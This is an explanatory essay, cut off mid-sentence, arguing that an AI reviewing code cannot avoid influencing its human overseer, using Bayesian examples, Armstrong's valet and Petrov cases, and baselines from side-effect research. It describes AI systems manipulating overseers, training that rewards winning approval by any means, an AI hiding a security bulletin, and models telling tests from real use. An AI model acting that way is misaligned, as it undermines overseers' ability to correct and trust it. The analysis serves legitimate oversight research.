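# Why an AI Cannot Avoid Influencing the Humans Who Oversee It

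## Overseers, influence and baselines

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can check what an AI system does, instruct it, correct it and switch it off. AI safety researchers call these people overseers. Overseers learn about an AI's work largely through what the AI writes and does, so its output changes what they believe, and often what they want and decide. Influence, in the broad sense, is any difference an AI makes to a person's beliefs, wants or decisions, whether good or bad, intended or not. No AI that is useful to its overseers can follow a rule against all influence on them, because a useful report can change its reader's mind. Researchers have therefore looked for rules that permit some influence and forbid the rest. Many of these rules compare the overseer with how she would have been in some other situation, such as one in which the AI did not exist.

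### What overseers do, and what they have to go on

An overseer reads an AI's reports, rates its answers, gives it instructions, approves or refuses the actions it proposes, and stops it when something goes wrong. A refusal affects one action, but a rating can affect how the system behaves later, because developers train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns people's ratings into a score and adjusts the system to earn a high one. The EU's AI Act lists similar tasks for overseers of the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* text, they must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system.

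Paul Christiano described the same relationship from the overseer's side in *Corrigibility* (2017). He wanted AI systems that would help him find out whether he had built the right AI, correct his mistakes, stay informed about the AI's behaviour, make better decisions and keep control of his resources. He called such systems corrigible. Nayebi (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a system that stays open to correction, shutdown and modification. A corrigible AI in Christiano's broader sense influences him at his own request, because it keeps him informed and helps him make better decisions.

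How well an overseer does any of this depends on what she knows when she decides. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists that information among its five principles of oversight, and cites an experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer. Information can also mislead by omission. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments in which an adviser argues for one answer and a judge who knows less decides whether to accept it. When people played the adviser, many of the judges' errors came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence.

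In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even when every report is accurate and the judge reaches the correct verdict, the debate leaves open what else she comes to believe. *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that people who think an AI knows more than they do are more likely to defer to it when they should not. Overseers cannot simply rely on their own tests of the system either. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so tests can miss dangerous capabilities.

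Overseers' attention is also scarce. Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on a user's behalf, have often asked the user's permission before each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's own agent approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

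The company published these numbers to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less at stake than real users because they were not working on their own projects. I would not read 13.6% as the rate for careful engineers on code they care about. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had just as little at stake at the start. Experienced users seem to respond by changing how they oversee the agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved fewer steps one by one but interrupted the agent more often.

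Volume makes all of this worse. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known work on how people could keep up with large amounts of AI output such as code. *READY or Not* (2026) notes that requiring review can give false assurance when reviewers cannot really do the checking.

### Why designers want to protect overseers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), argues in *User manipulation* that almost any goal can push an AI towards taking advantage of its overseers' ignorance. He considers an artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the range of a human mind, that depends on its programmers or users for some step towards its goal. Because their actions affect whether it succeeds, a search for the most effective plan will by default turn up plans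 that include influencing them. For example, an AI that does better by improving itself also does better if its programmers do not interfere with the improvement, and an AI that follows instructions does better if the instructions are easy.

Arbital, a website that hosted explanations of alignment ideas, has a companion entry that puts the point about instructions more exactly. Arbital's *User maximization* supposes that designers tell an AI to choose its behaviour *p* so as to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instruction *I*. If *I* is a constant, settled before the AI starts, the AI can raise that probability only by getting better at the task. If the user gives the instruction after dealing with the AI, then *I* depends on *p*, and the quantity to maximise becomes

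Pr(the AI carries out *I*(*p*)).

The designers have now told the AI to optimise everything, including the user. If a programmer is about to ask for a difficult repair and the AI says it is hopeless, the programmer may ask for a note in the documentation instead. This raises the AI's success rate but leaves the program broken.

This argument is about what a search for high scores tends to find, and it includes no measurements. It also applies only if the score depends on the overseer's later behaviour. Christiano describes an AI without that dependence, which picks each action according to what its overseer prefers in the short term. It turns off when she presses the off button because she prefers that, and it avoids misleading her for the same reason. He thinks it is fairly easy to predict whether an overseer would object to a manipulative action, and that this gets easier as systems become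 more capable.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, add that the pressure depends on a system's power, because a system that can hardly affect people gains little by trying and will often have a reason to try only when it can affect them easily. They also argue that training on human ratings probably rewards a system for winning approval by any available means. A possible example is the authoritative tone of language models' wrong answers, which may have fooled raters. Christiano's alternative shows that the pressure can be avoided in principle, but common training methods probably do not avoid it, so designers have good reason to want a rule that protects overseers.

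### A reviewer and her AI

A small example helps show what such a rule would forbid. Programmers at a company propose changes to its shared code, and a reviewer must either approve or reject each change before it can go in. Some changes contain a fault, and a faulty change can look much like a sound one. The reviewer wants to approve the sound changes and reject the faulty ones, but she does not have time to examine every line.

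An AI examines each change before it reaches the reviewer, and may report on it. In its report, the AI can describe the change as sound, point out a fault, or write nothing. The reviewer makes the decision and can also instruct the AI, rate its reports and switch it off.

Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar arrangement. An engineer named Kai lets an AI work unsupervised on his own code, but when the AI reviews a proposed change on his behalf, he goes back to checking each review himself.

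### Effect, incentive and aim

Suppose an AI reports that a change is sound, and the reviewer approves it. People who say the AI influenced her may mean any of three things.

People who say that an AI's report influenced a reviewer may mean that it had an effect on her, so that she approved a change she would otherwise have rejected. This is a claim about her, and it can be true whatever went on inside the AI. They may instead mean that the AI had an incentive to influence her, which depends on the objective its designers train it on. If the designers score the AI by how many changes the reviewer approves, a reassuring report raises the score, so the AI has an incentive to reassure her. Or they may mean that the AI aimed to influence her. Carroll, Chan and colleagues speak of intent when one can understand a system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, and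 they stress that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind or moral status. The AI has an aim in this sense if the process that produced its reassuring report had her approval as a goal.

An effect, an incentive and an aim can easily occur separately. When a compiler, the program that translates code into a form the machine can run, prints a warning that leads a reviewer to reject a change, it affects the reviewer without any incentive or aim to do so. An AI may have an incentive that it never acts on because its training was too short or its abilities too weak. It may also have an aim and fail because the reviewer sees through its report. Carroll, Chan and colleagues even allow that a system with random, untrained settings could happen to manipulate someone, though the chance is minute.

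Aims are the hardest of these to establish, and researchers disagree on how. One test that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss is to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour adapts. If the reviewer stops trusting reports that call a change "safe", an AI that aims at her approval should find other wording that wins it, whereas an AI without that aim has no reason to.

A rule on influence has to choose whether to ban effects, incentives or aims. Enforcing a ban on effects requires comparing the reviewer with how she would otherwise have been. To ban incentives, designers need to look at the training objective, which they can do before any reviewer has read a report. A ban on aims requires evidence about how the AI arrives at its output, which is often hard to get because language models have no readable list of their plans.

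None of the three is the same as manipulation, which is an objectionable kind of influence. People disagree about where manipulation begins. Carroll, Chan and colleagues find that definitions draw on incentives, intent, harm and covertness, meaning the degree to which the person is unaware of the attempt to change her. On their account, an attempt she knows about is persuasion if she agrees to it and coercion if she does not.

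### Beliefs, wants and decisions

It also matters whether the AI changes the reviewer's beliefs (this code change contains a fault), wants (she would rather delay a release than ship a security hole) or decisions (reject). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) combines a person's beliefs, preferences and emotions into one "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the AI does. This is convenient for the mathematics, but it hides a difference that matters for judging influence. Someone can check the reviewer's new belief against the code, but can't use the code to determine how much delay is worth accepting to avoid a security hole.

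Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a user, Alice, whose wants change under the influence of her AI assistant. She asks it to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than reminding her of them. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, though the Alice who made the request might be horrified. Such a shift can happen without anyone planning it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a recommender system, tuned for immediate enjoyment, that serves more and more short, fast, highly stimulating content and may change what its users are inclined to want.

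A person's decisions can change even when her beliefs and wants do not. Carroll, Chan and colleagues cite organ-donor forms, where a different default greatly increases registrations because changing the answer takes effort. If the reviewer's screen came with "approve" already ticked, she would probably approve more changes without having learned anything about them. More often, beliefs, wants and decisions are linked. A report of a fault changes her belief, the belief changes her decision, and a year of such reports may make her care more about security.

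### Policies, null actions and baselines

Claiming that the AI affected the reviewer requires comparing her with some baseline, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues ask, "relative to what?" A visit to the doctor shows how much the conclusion depends on the answer.

A man who has had a cough for a week believes he has pneumonia and wants antibiotics. The doctor listens to his chest, tells him he has a virus that will pass, and sends him home without a prescription. Compared with an hour earlier, the man has changed a good deal, since he no longer believes he has pneumonia or wants the drug. Compared with how he would have been without the visit, the size of the change depends on when it is measured. That evening he would still have been worrying, but three weeks later the cough would have cleared up by itself and he would have dropped the belief anyway, so the doctor's lasting effect on it is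 close to nothing. Compared with how he would have been after seeing the doctor across the street, who prescribes antibiotics for every cough, the main difference is that he does not take the pills.

A baseline is the situation with which one compares a person. The man before the visit is a starting-state baseline, which for an AI is the overseer before the AI began to act. The man who never saw a doctor corresponds to the no-AI baseline, which is how the overseer would have developed if the AI had not existed or had always done nothing. The doctor across the street corresponds to a rival system. All three comparisons are legitimate, but they answer different questions. Someone who wonders whether the appointment was worth the trouble should compare it with no visit, while someone choosing between doctors should compare it with a visit to the other doctor.

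The doctor's policy is the rule that determines what she does in each situation, including situations that never arise. For example, she prescribes antibiotics for a bacterial infection, reassures a patient who has a virus, and calls an ambulance for a collapsed lung. The man with the cough sees only one application of this rule. The null action is the option that counts as doing nothing, but it can be unclear which option that is. The doctor could refuse the appointment, or she could hear the man out and say nothing, which would probably frighten him.

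The choice of baseline is just as open for AI systems. Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume for their analysis that a policy of always taking the null action exists, and measure influence against it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask whether the absence of a recommender system should mean random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. *Constructive Alignment* leaves the choice of baseline to each case, on the grounds that culture and a person's stage of development affect which one is appropriate.

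The AI's policy determines which report the reviewer receives for each change a programmer might propose, and its null action is an empty report. Her starting state is whatever she believed when she opened the change. In the no-AI baseline, she judges the change without any AI involved. An empty report does not quite reproduce either condition, because she knows the AI has examined the change and may infer something from the empty report.

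## Why a rule against all influence cannot be kept

Suppose the company, as a precaution, forbids its AI from doing anything that changes what the reviewer believes, wants or decides. An AI that examines code changes for her cannot follow this rule. The argument for this has three premises.

1. The reviewer responds to what the AI outputs, since a report that could never alter her beliefs or decisions would be useless to her.
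2. She also responds when the AI writes nothing or refuses to report, because she can infer something from that too.
3. If the AI can predict how she will respond to each of its options, then in picking an option it also picks an effect on her. It has no option that comes without an effect.

Therefore every option influences her, and a rule that forbids all influence leaves the AI nothing it may do.

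The premises about reports and silence are enough to show that the AI will affect the reviewer. The premise about prediction matters for responsibility. A compiler's warnings also affect the reviewer, but the compiler cannot compare the effects that different warnings would have on her. An AI that can predict her reactions is more like a doctor who knows a patient well and, when choosing what to tell him, also chooses whether he goes home worried.

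### The reviewer's arithmetic

The reviewer knows from experience that 70% of proposed changes are sound and 30% are faulty. Approving a faulty change is worse than delaying a sound one, so she approves a change only when she is at least 80% sure that it is sound. The AI puts a warning, or flag, on 80% of the faulty changes and, by mistake, on 10% of the sound ones, and writes nothing about the others. She knows both rates.

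Out of 100 changes, the AI flags 24 of the 30 faulty ones and 7 of the 70 sound ones, for a total of 31 flags. When she sees a flag, the chance that the change is sound is 7 in 31, or about 23%. The AI writes nothing about the other 69 changes, 63 of which are sound, so its silence raises her belief that a change is sound to about 91%.

| Situation | Changes out of 100 | Her belief that the change is sound | Her decision |
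|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 70% | Reject |
| The AI flags the change | 31 | About 23% | Reject |
| The AI writes nothing | 69 | About 91% | Approve |

Without the AI she approves no changes, because her 70% confidence falls short of her threshold, but with it she approves 69% of them. A flag lowers her confidence a lot but doesn't change her decision, since she would have rejected the change anyway. The AI changes her decision only when it raises no flag, so an empty report, which a designer might choose as the harmless option, is the only report that gets code into the product.

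Her average belief, meanwhile, does not move. She ends up at about 23% on 31 changes and about 91% on 69, which averages to the 70% she started with. The average always stays the same when someone updates correctly on evidence whose reliability she knows. An auditor who tracked only her average belief would find no influence, although the AI had reversed 69 decisions out of every 100.

Could the AI's silence carry no information? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Before any report, the odds that a change is sound are 7 to 3. Silence multiplies those odds by

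(1 − *s*) / (1 − *f*),

where *s* is the share of sound changes that the AI flags and *f* is the share of faulty ones. Here the multiplier is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5, which turns 7 to 3 into 63 to 6. A flag multiplies the odds by *s* / *f*, or one eighth, which gives 7 to 24. Silence leaves the odds alone only if its multiplier is 1, and that requires *s* = *f*. An AI that flags 30% of the sound changes and 30% of the faulty ones meets this condition, and so does an AI that never flags anything. Either would leave her at 70% on every change, and she would reject them all, just as she did without it.

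Writing longer reports does not help the AI keep the rule. If no report it might write would change the overseer's belief about whether a change is sound, then it must be as likely to write each report about a sound change as about a faulty one. Such reports cannot help her tell sound changes from faulty ones, so the AI can keep the rule only by giving her no useful information.

Flagging sound and faulty changes at the same rate satisfies the rule only if the reviewer knows the rates are the same. Suppose the AI flags 31% of all changes at random, and she mistakes it for the careful AI in the table. She still puts the chance that a change is sound at 23% if it is flagged and 91% if it isn't, and she approves 69 changes out of 100. About 21 of those are faulty, compared with 6 for the careful AI.

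Refusing to assess code influences the overseer, just as silence does. If the AI refuses when code is too tangled for it to follow, and tangled code has more faults than simple code, then a refusal is evidence that the change has faults. If the AI refuses at random, the overseer learns nothing from the refusal, but she has still spent time waiting for a report.

### The valet and the photographs

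The reviewer in this example knows she wants sound code, and each change either contains a fault or does not. *The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) describes a person whose wants are much less settled. An ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews in his will, and he asks his valet to bring him the family photograph albums to look through. He does not have time to look at every page, so the valet can influence the will by putting a few charming or unflattering pictures of one grandnephew on top.

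Armstrong suggests that the valet bring a representative selection of photographs or, better still, ask what the billionaire wants to base his choice on and choose photographs relevant to that. This is clearly better behaviour, but it still influences the will. If the valet brings the albums in the order they stand on the shelf, the billionaire sees whoever comes first. If the valet brings nothing, the billionaire decides from memory, which probably favours whoever visited last.

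In a harder version of Armstrong's case, the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after some gentle coaxing. The valet must decide whether to coax him. In another version, the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he underestimates his decline and misremembers his younger self. The valet could defer to the billionaire as he is now, as he used to be, or as he thinks he used to be, and each choice might lead to a different will.

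In the hardest version, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him and then help him pick the best one. The valet could dwell on administrative costs, tell moving stories, or introduce him to effective altruism, a movement that compares charities by how much good they do with each donation. He could emphasise health, animals or economic development. Each approach fits the billionaire's vague ideas, and each would leave him with different values. The valet can no longer offer a representative selection, because the billionaire has not settled what it should represent. He cannot leave the billionaire unchanged either, since the billionaire asked to be taught.

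Armstrong concludes that an AI in the valet's position has to work out the human's true values, and that corrigibility adds little once it has done so. This claim is much stronger than the impossibility argument requires. Replying to the post, Christiano preferred to judge the AI by what it is trying to achieve rather than by its effects. The charity case supports the more modest claim that when a person asks for help in forming his wants, any real help will change them.

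Yudkowsky objected that an AI might sometimes have no corrigible action available, in which case it could report that. Armstrong accepted that this answered his example, but still found it hard to see how a powerful AI, whose actions affect people in many ways, could do anything at all while staying corrigible on those terms. Later in 2018 he described a situation in which reporting the problem would make things worse.

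Armstrong's example is based on Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, Petrov is watching what looks like an attack and has decided not to alert his superiors. His AI asks whether he needs advice, and he requests documentation on computer malfunctions. The AI has time to show him one of two introductory texts. He will raise the alarm, and perhaps start a nuclear war, if he reads text A but not if he reads text B. If the AI replies that it cannot answer, the exchange will have broken his train of thought, and he will raise the alarm.

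Petrov would have stayed with his decision if the AI had never spoken, but it can no longer choose silence once it has offered advice. Text B would lead him to the same decision, but an AI that showed him B for this reason would be choosing whether he raises the alarm. A more informative refusal, such as a message that the available texts are inconclusive, does not solve the problem. That message is itself an expert finding, and a cautious officer might take it as a sign of a malfunction.

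The example assumes that the AI can predict Petrov perfectly, which no real system could do, but a weaker assumption is enough. If the AI has any reason to think that A makes an alarm more likely than B does, its choice between them is also a choice between a higher and a lower chance of an alarm. It could sensibly ignore this and pick the more accurate or more relevant text, but Petrov's decision would still depend on which one he read.

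### Silence in communication theory, frames in economics

In 1967, long before language models, Paul Watzlawick, Janet Beavin and Don Jackson proposed as an axiom of human communication that one cannot not communicate. They reasoned that behaviour has no opposite. A person in company is always behaving in some way, and others can read a message in silence or stillness as well as in words.

The axiom has drawn a lot of criticism, some of it from Beavin herself, who later published as Janet Bavelas. Godat and Czerny (2021), in *The Big Misunderstanding*, explain that the original had run together the claim that all behaviour is communication and the claim that, in the presence of other people, some of one's behaviour must communicate something. Bavelas separated the two and came to regard the first as an error, but the second can still be true. For instance, people who want to avoid talking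 to a stranger often look away quickly when their eyes meet, which communicates that they are not available.

Godat and Czerny also use a distinction from a 1972 paper by Wiener and colleagues. Someone who holds a hand to his ear like a telephone while talking about a call means to communicate. An onlooker who sees someone scratch a mosquito bite will infer that it itches, even though the person scratching doesn't mean to communicate. When a person moves a little toe, he usually means nothing by it and nobody infers anything.

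The argument about AI depends only on the kind of behaviour in the mosquito-bite example. When the AI writes nothing about a change, the reviewer infers that the change is probably sound, whether or not the AI or its designers meant to convey this. Other features of the AI's output, such as the width of a report's margins, are more like the little toe, and the reviewer will probably not react to them. So, as with Bavelas's correction, it would be wrong to claim that every detail of an AI's output influences its overseer. But every option open to the AI, taken as a whole, will have some effect on her as long as she relies on it for information.

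A similar debate concerns how choices are presented. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein point out that whoever lays out a cafeteria has to put some dish first, and that the order affects what people eat. Since every layout frames the choice somehow, they argue, the manager may as well pick one that is good for the customers. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied that although some framing is unavoidable, this does not justify choosing a frame to steer people. Carroll and colleagues mention nudging and persuasion as kinds of influence that people might consider benign, which is closer to Thaler and Sunstein's view.

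Hausman and Welch's reply limits what the impossibility argument can excuse. An AI cannot avoid influencing its reviewer, but that does not make every kind of influence acceptable. It has to present its findings in some order, and any order may affect her decision. But her usual tiredness by the last page is not an acceptable reason to put the worst fault there.

### Objections to the premises

One might object that this conclusion is trivial, because a definition of influence this broad covers even the weather. Demeter (2012) raises the same objection to Watzlawick's axiom in communication theory, arguing that it is "either false or meaningless". One natural reading is that if communicating requires an intention, the axiom is false because people often don't communicate, and if it only requires that somebody could read something into the behaviour, the axiom is meaningless because it rules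 nothing out.

There is some truth in this. Many definitions in the field are just as broad. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) quote one that defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, which would include every correct answer that told someone something new. But the arithmetic is needed, as well as the definition of influence, to show that an AI can avoid moving the reviewer's beliefs only by being uninformative. The broad definition also allows for differences of degree, since a shift from 70% to 91% is larger than one from 70% to 72%.

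The alignment researcher Max Harms has proposed a rule of this kind, which would penalise an AI for any change it makes to a human's values, including changes from good advice (discussed in Byrnes, 2026, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*). Harms offered it as a stopgap because he did not know how to define the bad changes separately, and he admitted that it would discourage the AI even from discussing the history of philosophy.

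An AI cannot influence anyone through output that nobody reads. The argument depends on overseers responding to the AI's output, so it does not apply to an AI that tidies old log files no one ever opens. But nobody is overseeing that AI. A reviewer who never sees what an AI does cannot correct it, so keeping the rule this way would prevent her from doing her job.

Complete isolation is also rare. If the AI changes the product without showing the reviewer, she will still notice whether it crashes more or less often, and will trust the AI accordingly. During training, developers can have an AI write answers that nobody reads, but people will read its answers once it is in use.

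A third objection is that an AI with no model of its overseers cannot compare its effects on them, so it cannot choose among those effects. A smoke alarm, for example, wakes people with no model of them. The objection is sound, and it defeats the premise about prediction for simple systems. But the alarm still influences the people it wakes, so it would break a rule against all influence, as a more sophisticated system would.

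Training can also select how a system influences people, even if the system does not model anyone. Take two versions of the reviewer's AI, each with fixed flag rates and no information about her. Both flag 10% of sound changes, but the careful version flags 80% of faulty ones and the lax version only 50%. Out of 100 changes, the lax version leaves 63 sound ones and 15 faulty ones unflagged. When it writes nothing, her belief that the change is sound therefore rises to 63 in 78, or about 81%. That is just above her threshold, so she approves 78 changes instead of the 69 she would approve with the careful version. If the developers keep whichever version gets more approvals, they will keep the lax one, and 15 faulty changes will get through instead of 6.

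The developers could keep testing laxer versions. If the AI flagged only 45% of faulty changes, its silence would raise her belief that a change is sound to only about 79%, and she would go back to approving nothing. If it still wrongly flags 10% of sound changes, the version with the most approvals is one that flags 47.5% of faulty changes, because its silence raises her belief to exactly 80%, her threshold for approval. Choosing the version with the most approvals would therefore fit the AI to her threshold, although nobody programmed that threshold into the AI and the AI has no representation of her. Training on human ratings could work in much the same way.

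### If the rule only forbids manipulation

The best objection is that nobody meant to forbid all influence. Designers want an AI that does not manipulate its overseers, and a warning about a real fault is not manipulation. This is surely what most designers intend, and the impossibility argument does not apply to a rule against manipulation. Some commentators call any influence manipulation if the influencer can predict its result, even the choice between slides and plain text. By that definition, anyone who knows her colleagues well manipulates them whenever she speaks to them.

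The designers still have to specify what the AI must avoid. El-Sayed and Brown quote one definition of AI deception as the systematic creation of false beliefs for the sake of some outcome other than the truth. This covers an AI that reports faulty code as sound to win approval, but it does not obviously cover the valet teaching the billionaire about charities, since the valet could steer him towards any of several causes using only true statements. Byrnes makes the more general point that even plain facts can change what a person wants.

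Designers might instead list the forbidden methods, such as tricks, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information. Armstrong doubts that such a list could be complete. An AI that could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour of conversation would not need any of the listed methods. Writers on Arbital expect a penalty for manipulation to fail in a similar way. An AI with a strong incentive to manipulate its operators would look for behaviour that had the same result without meeting the definition of manipulation. These writers would prefer designers to remove the incentive, so that the AI never searches for such behaviour.

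Byrnes has a more radical doubt, that manipulation may have no precise definition at all. He thinks people call an action manipulated when they trace it back to somebody else's will. If Bob lies about what a button does and someone else presses it, people treat Bob as the source of the action. This treats a person's will as having no causes of its own, but people's decisions and even their deepest wants depend on their circumstances. An AI that could model an overseer well would see how its own reports affected her decisions and wants. Byrnes expects the distinction between advising and manipulating her to look less and less coherent to such an AI as its predictions improved.

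People who become good at influencing others seem to have a similar problem. Byrnes observes that they tend to describe what they do as counsel, inspiration or charismatic leadership, and that books on the subject have titles like *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, which don't mention manipulation. He fears that an AI could likewise change people's norms gradually while regarding everything it did as helpful advice.

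He is concerned with a hypothetical future AI whose motivations resemble those of the human brain, and he declines to comment on language models. Even if he is right that manipulation has no precise definition, many cases are clear enough. The reviewer does not need a theory of free will to forbid invented test results or threats, and developers can train an AI to avoid both. Influence that is honest, pleasant and effective, like the valet's lessons about charity, is harder to rule out because none of its methods looks wrong by itself. Comparing the person with how they would otherwise have turned out might catch such cases without a list of methods.

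## Choosing the world to compare with

To compare an overseer with how she would otherwise have turned out, one has to define "otherwise". Carroll and colleagues do this in their work on AI and changing preferences. They write θ for a person's cognitive state and follow it through time as a path, θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Chance affects the path, so each policy an AI might follow produces a distribution of paths, some likelier than others. For comparison they use a null policy, which takes the null action every time. A policy π influences the person if

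P(path of θ | π) ≠ P(path of θ | null policy).

The AI influences her if some course her mind might take is more or less likely than it would have been if the AI had always done nothing.

In the case of the man with the cough, the doctor's influence seemed to depend on when one looked. The formula compares whole paths, and the man's path was different in the first week, so the doctor influenced him. The formula also counts influence on people whose beliefs never change. In one of the paper's examples, an AI can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, and Bob returns to his ordinary views whenever it does nothing. If Bob already believes the theories when he meets the AI, and it keeps showing him more, his beliefs stay the same. The AI still influences him, because he would have stopped believing the theories if it had done nothing.

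Under the null policy, the reviewer gets an empty report on every change. If she knows that the AI never writes anything, her belief that a change is sound stays at 70% each time. When the AI does review the changes, a flag lowers that belief and an empty report raises it. The distributions of her beliefs differ between the two policies, so the AI influences her. The formula doesn't measure how much it influences her or distinguish good influence from bad.

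### Four baselines on one Friday

The null policy is only one possible baseline. The others come mostly from research on side effects, the damage an AI does in passing while it pursues a task, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated the choice of baseline as a separate decision from the choice of how to measure distance from it. Applied to an overseer instead of a room, the candidates are:

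- the starting-state baseline: her state when the AI began work, however long ago that was;
- the never-switched-on baseline: her state today in a world where nobody turned the AI on;
- the always-silent baseline: her state today if the AI had been running but had taken the null action every time;
- the step-by-step baseline: her state today if the AI had done everything it did up to its latest action, and had then taken the null action instead.

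The never-switched-on and always-silent baselines are both versions of the no-AI baseline. The formula above uses the always-silent version.

Suppose the reviewer is deciding how much to trust a library, a package of outside code that the company's product depends on. On Monday, when the AI starts work, she is 70% confident that the library is secure. By Thursday evening, after four reports, her confidence is 60%, and Friday's report lowers it to 55%. If the AI had written nothing on Friday, her confidence would have stayed at 60%. If it had been running all week and written nothing, she would have assumed it had found no problem, and her confidence would have risen to 85%. If nobody had switched it on, she would have read a public security bulletin herself, and her confidence would have fallen to 40%.

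| Baseline | Her confidence in that situation | Influence on her actual 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state (Monday) | 70% | 15 points down |
| Never switched on | 40% | 15 points up |
| On but always silent | 85% | 30 points down |
| Step by step (silent on Friday only) | 60% | 5 points down |

Every row describes the same reviewer on the same Friday, but the AI has raised or lowered her trust by 5 to 30 points.

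The starting-state baseline is the easiest to use, because someone only has to record the reviewer's views on Monday. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which tests AI agents for side effects in simulated worlds, notes that this baseline requires no computation but counts every natural change as the agent's doing. If a colleague talks the reviewer out of trusting the library while the AI does nothing, the baseline still attributes that change to the AI.

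Comparing her confidence on Friday with her confidence on Monday can also miss real influence. Suppose the AI keeps the security bulletin from reaching her, so she is still at 70% on Friday. Her confidence hasn't changed since Monday, but it is 30 points higher than it would have been if nobody had switched the AI on that week.

### What "no AI" means

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to define the never-switched-on baseline precisely. They imagined an AI that starts only if a signal gets along a wire running through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The baseline is the world one should expect given that the signal failed. The designers need some small chance that the AI stays off because a comparison with a world that had no chance of happening would have no definite probabilities.

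They concede in a footnote that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. The reviewer's company would do the same. In its "world without the AI", an engineer would notice the problem and have the AI running within hours. To get a useful baseline, we have to assume that nobody does this, even though people would.

The always-silent baseline avoids that difficulty, but comparing with a silent AI is different from comparing with no AI. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that even an idle system can affect its surroundings. With no system at all, the reviewer approves none of the 100 changes. With an AI that is running but always silent, the outcome depends on what she takes the silence to mean. If she mistakes it for the careful AI, she is 91% sure of every change and approves all 100, including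 the 30 faulty ones.

So the careful AI leads her to approve 69, which is 69 more than in the first situation and 31 fewer than in the other. She would eventually realize she had been fooled, because the product would start to break. An always-silent baseline therefore has to include a forecast of how soon she would realize it.

The company might also have bought a competitor's system. If that system resembled the lax version of the AI, she would have approved 78 changes, and the careful AI would have lowered approvals by 9. Recommender systems raise the same problem. Carroll and colleagues report that studies of them perhaps most often use a reverse chronological feed as the comparison. In their own clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as the null action because a site that ranks posts by votes would probably show it by default, though they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

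The effect of a null action also depends on what has just happened. If the reviewer asks the AI whether it checked the login code and gets an empty reply, she will probably take it as a no or a malfunction. Stopping partway through a report can do more harm. If the AI has written "safe to approve" and stops before adding "once the database has been updated", the reviewer could approve too early, but the step-by-step baseline would still treat the AI as having done nothing.

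Lindner and colleagues make the same point with a self-driving car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. They suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for such cases, but warn that this is slow and not always possible. The reviewer's company could define the null action as a fixed notice that no assessment is available. That would make the comparison definite, but the baseline would be a reviewer who has just learned that her tool has failed.

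Armstrong and Levinstein ran into a similar problem, because any coherent message shows that the AI was on. One of their remedies is to put something else in the box, such as a person or a simple chatbot, that would answer if the AI did not. A reply alone then no longer shows that the AI was on, and the "no AI" case becomes one in which the substitute answers.

### Worlds that come apart

Even when people agree on what "no AI" means, the two worlds being compared soon have little in common. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that everything an AI does or fails to do rearranges particles, and that the differences compound. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because he gets apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice rather than Bob, and Alice wins. They don't think this should count as a large impact, since many other small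 things could have swung the election. Naiff and Goel (2023) add in *Low-impact agency* that lifting a finger may change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born.

A report that takes the reviewer four minutes to read may make her miss a colleague at the coffee machine, and a year later she may have had different conversations and hold different opinions about many things. Some of these differences would slightly change the probabilities of her possible paths. Under a strict reading of Carroll and colleagues' definition, any such change is influence, however small or accidental.

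One repair is to compare probabilities over a limited set of facts. *SafeLife 1.0* does the first half of this by running its simulated world many times with the agent and many times without it, then comparing the two spreads of outcomes. Armstrong and Levinstein would describe the world with millions or billions of chosen variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one combination of values for all of them, their simplest measure is

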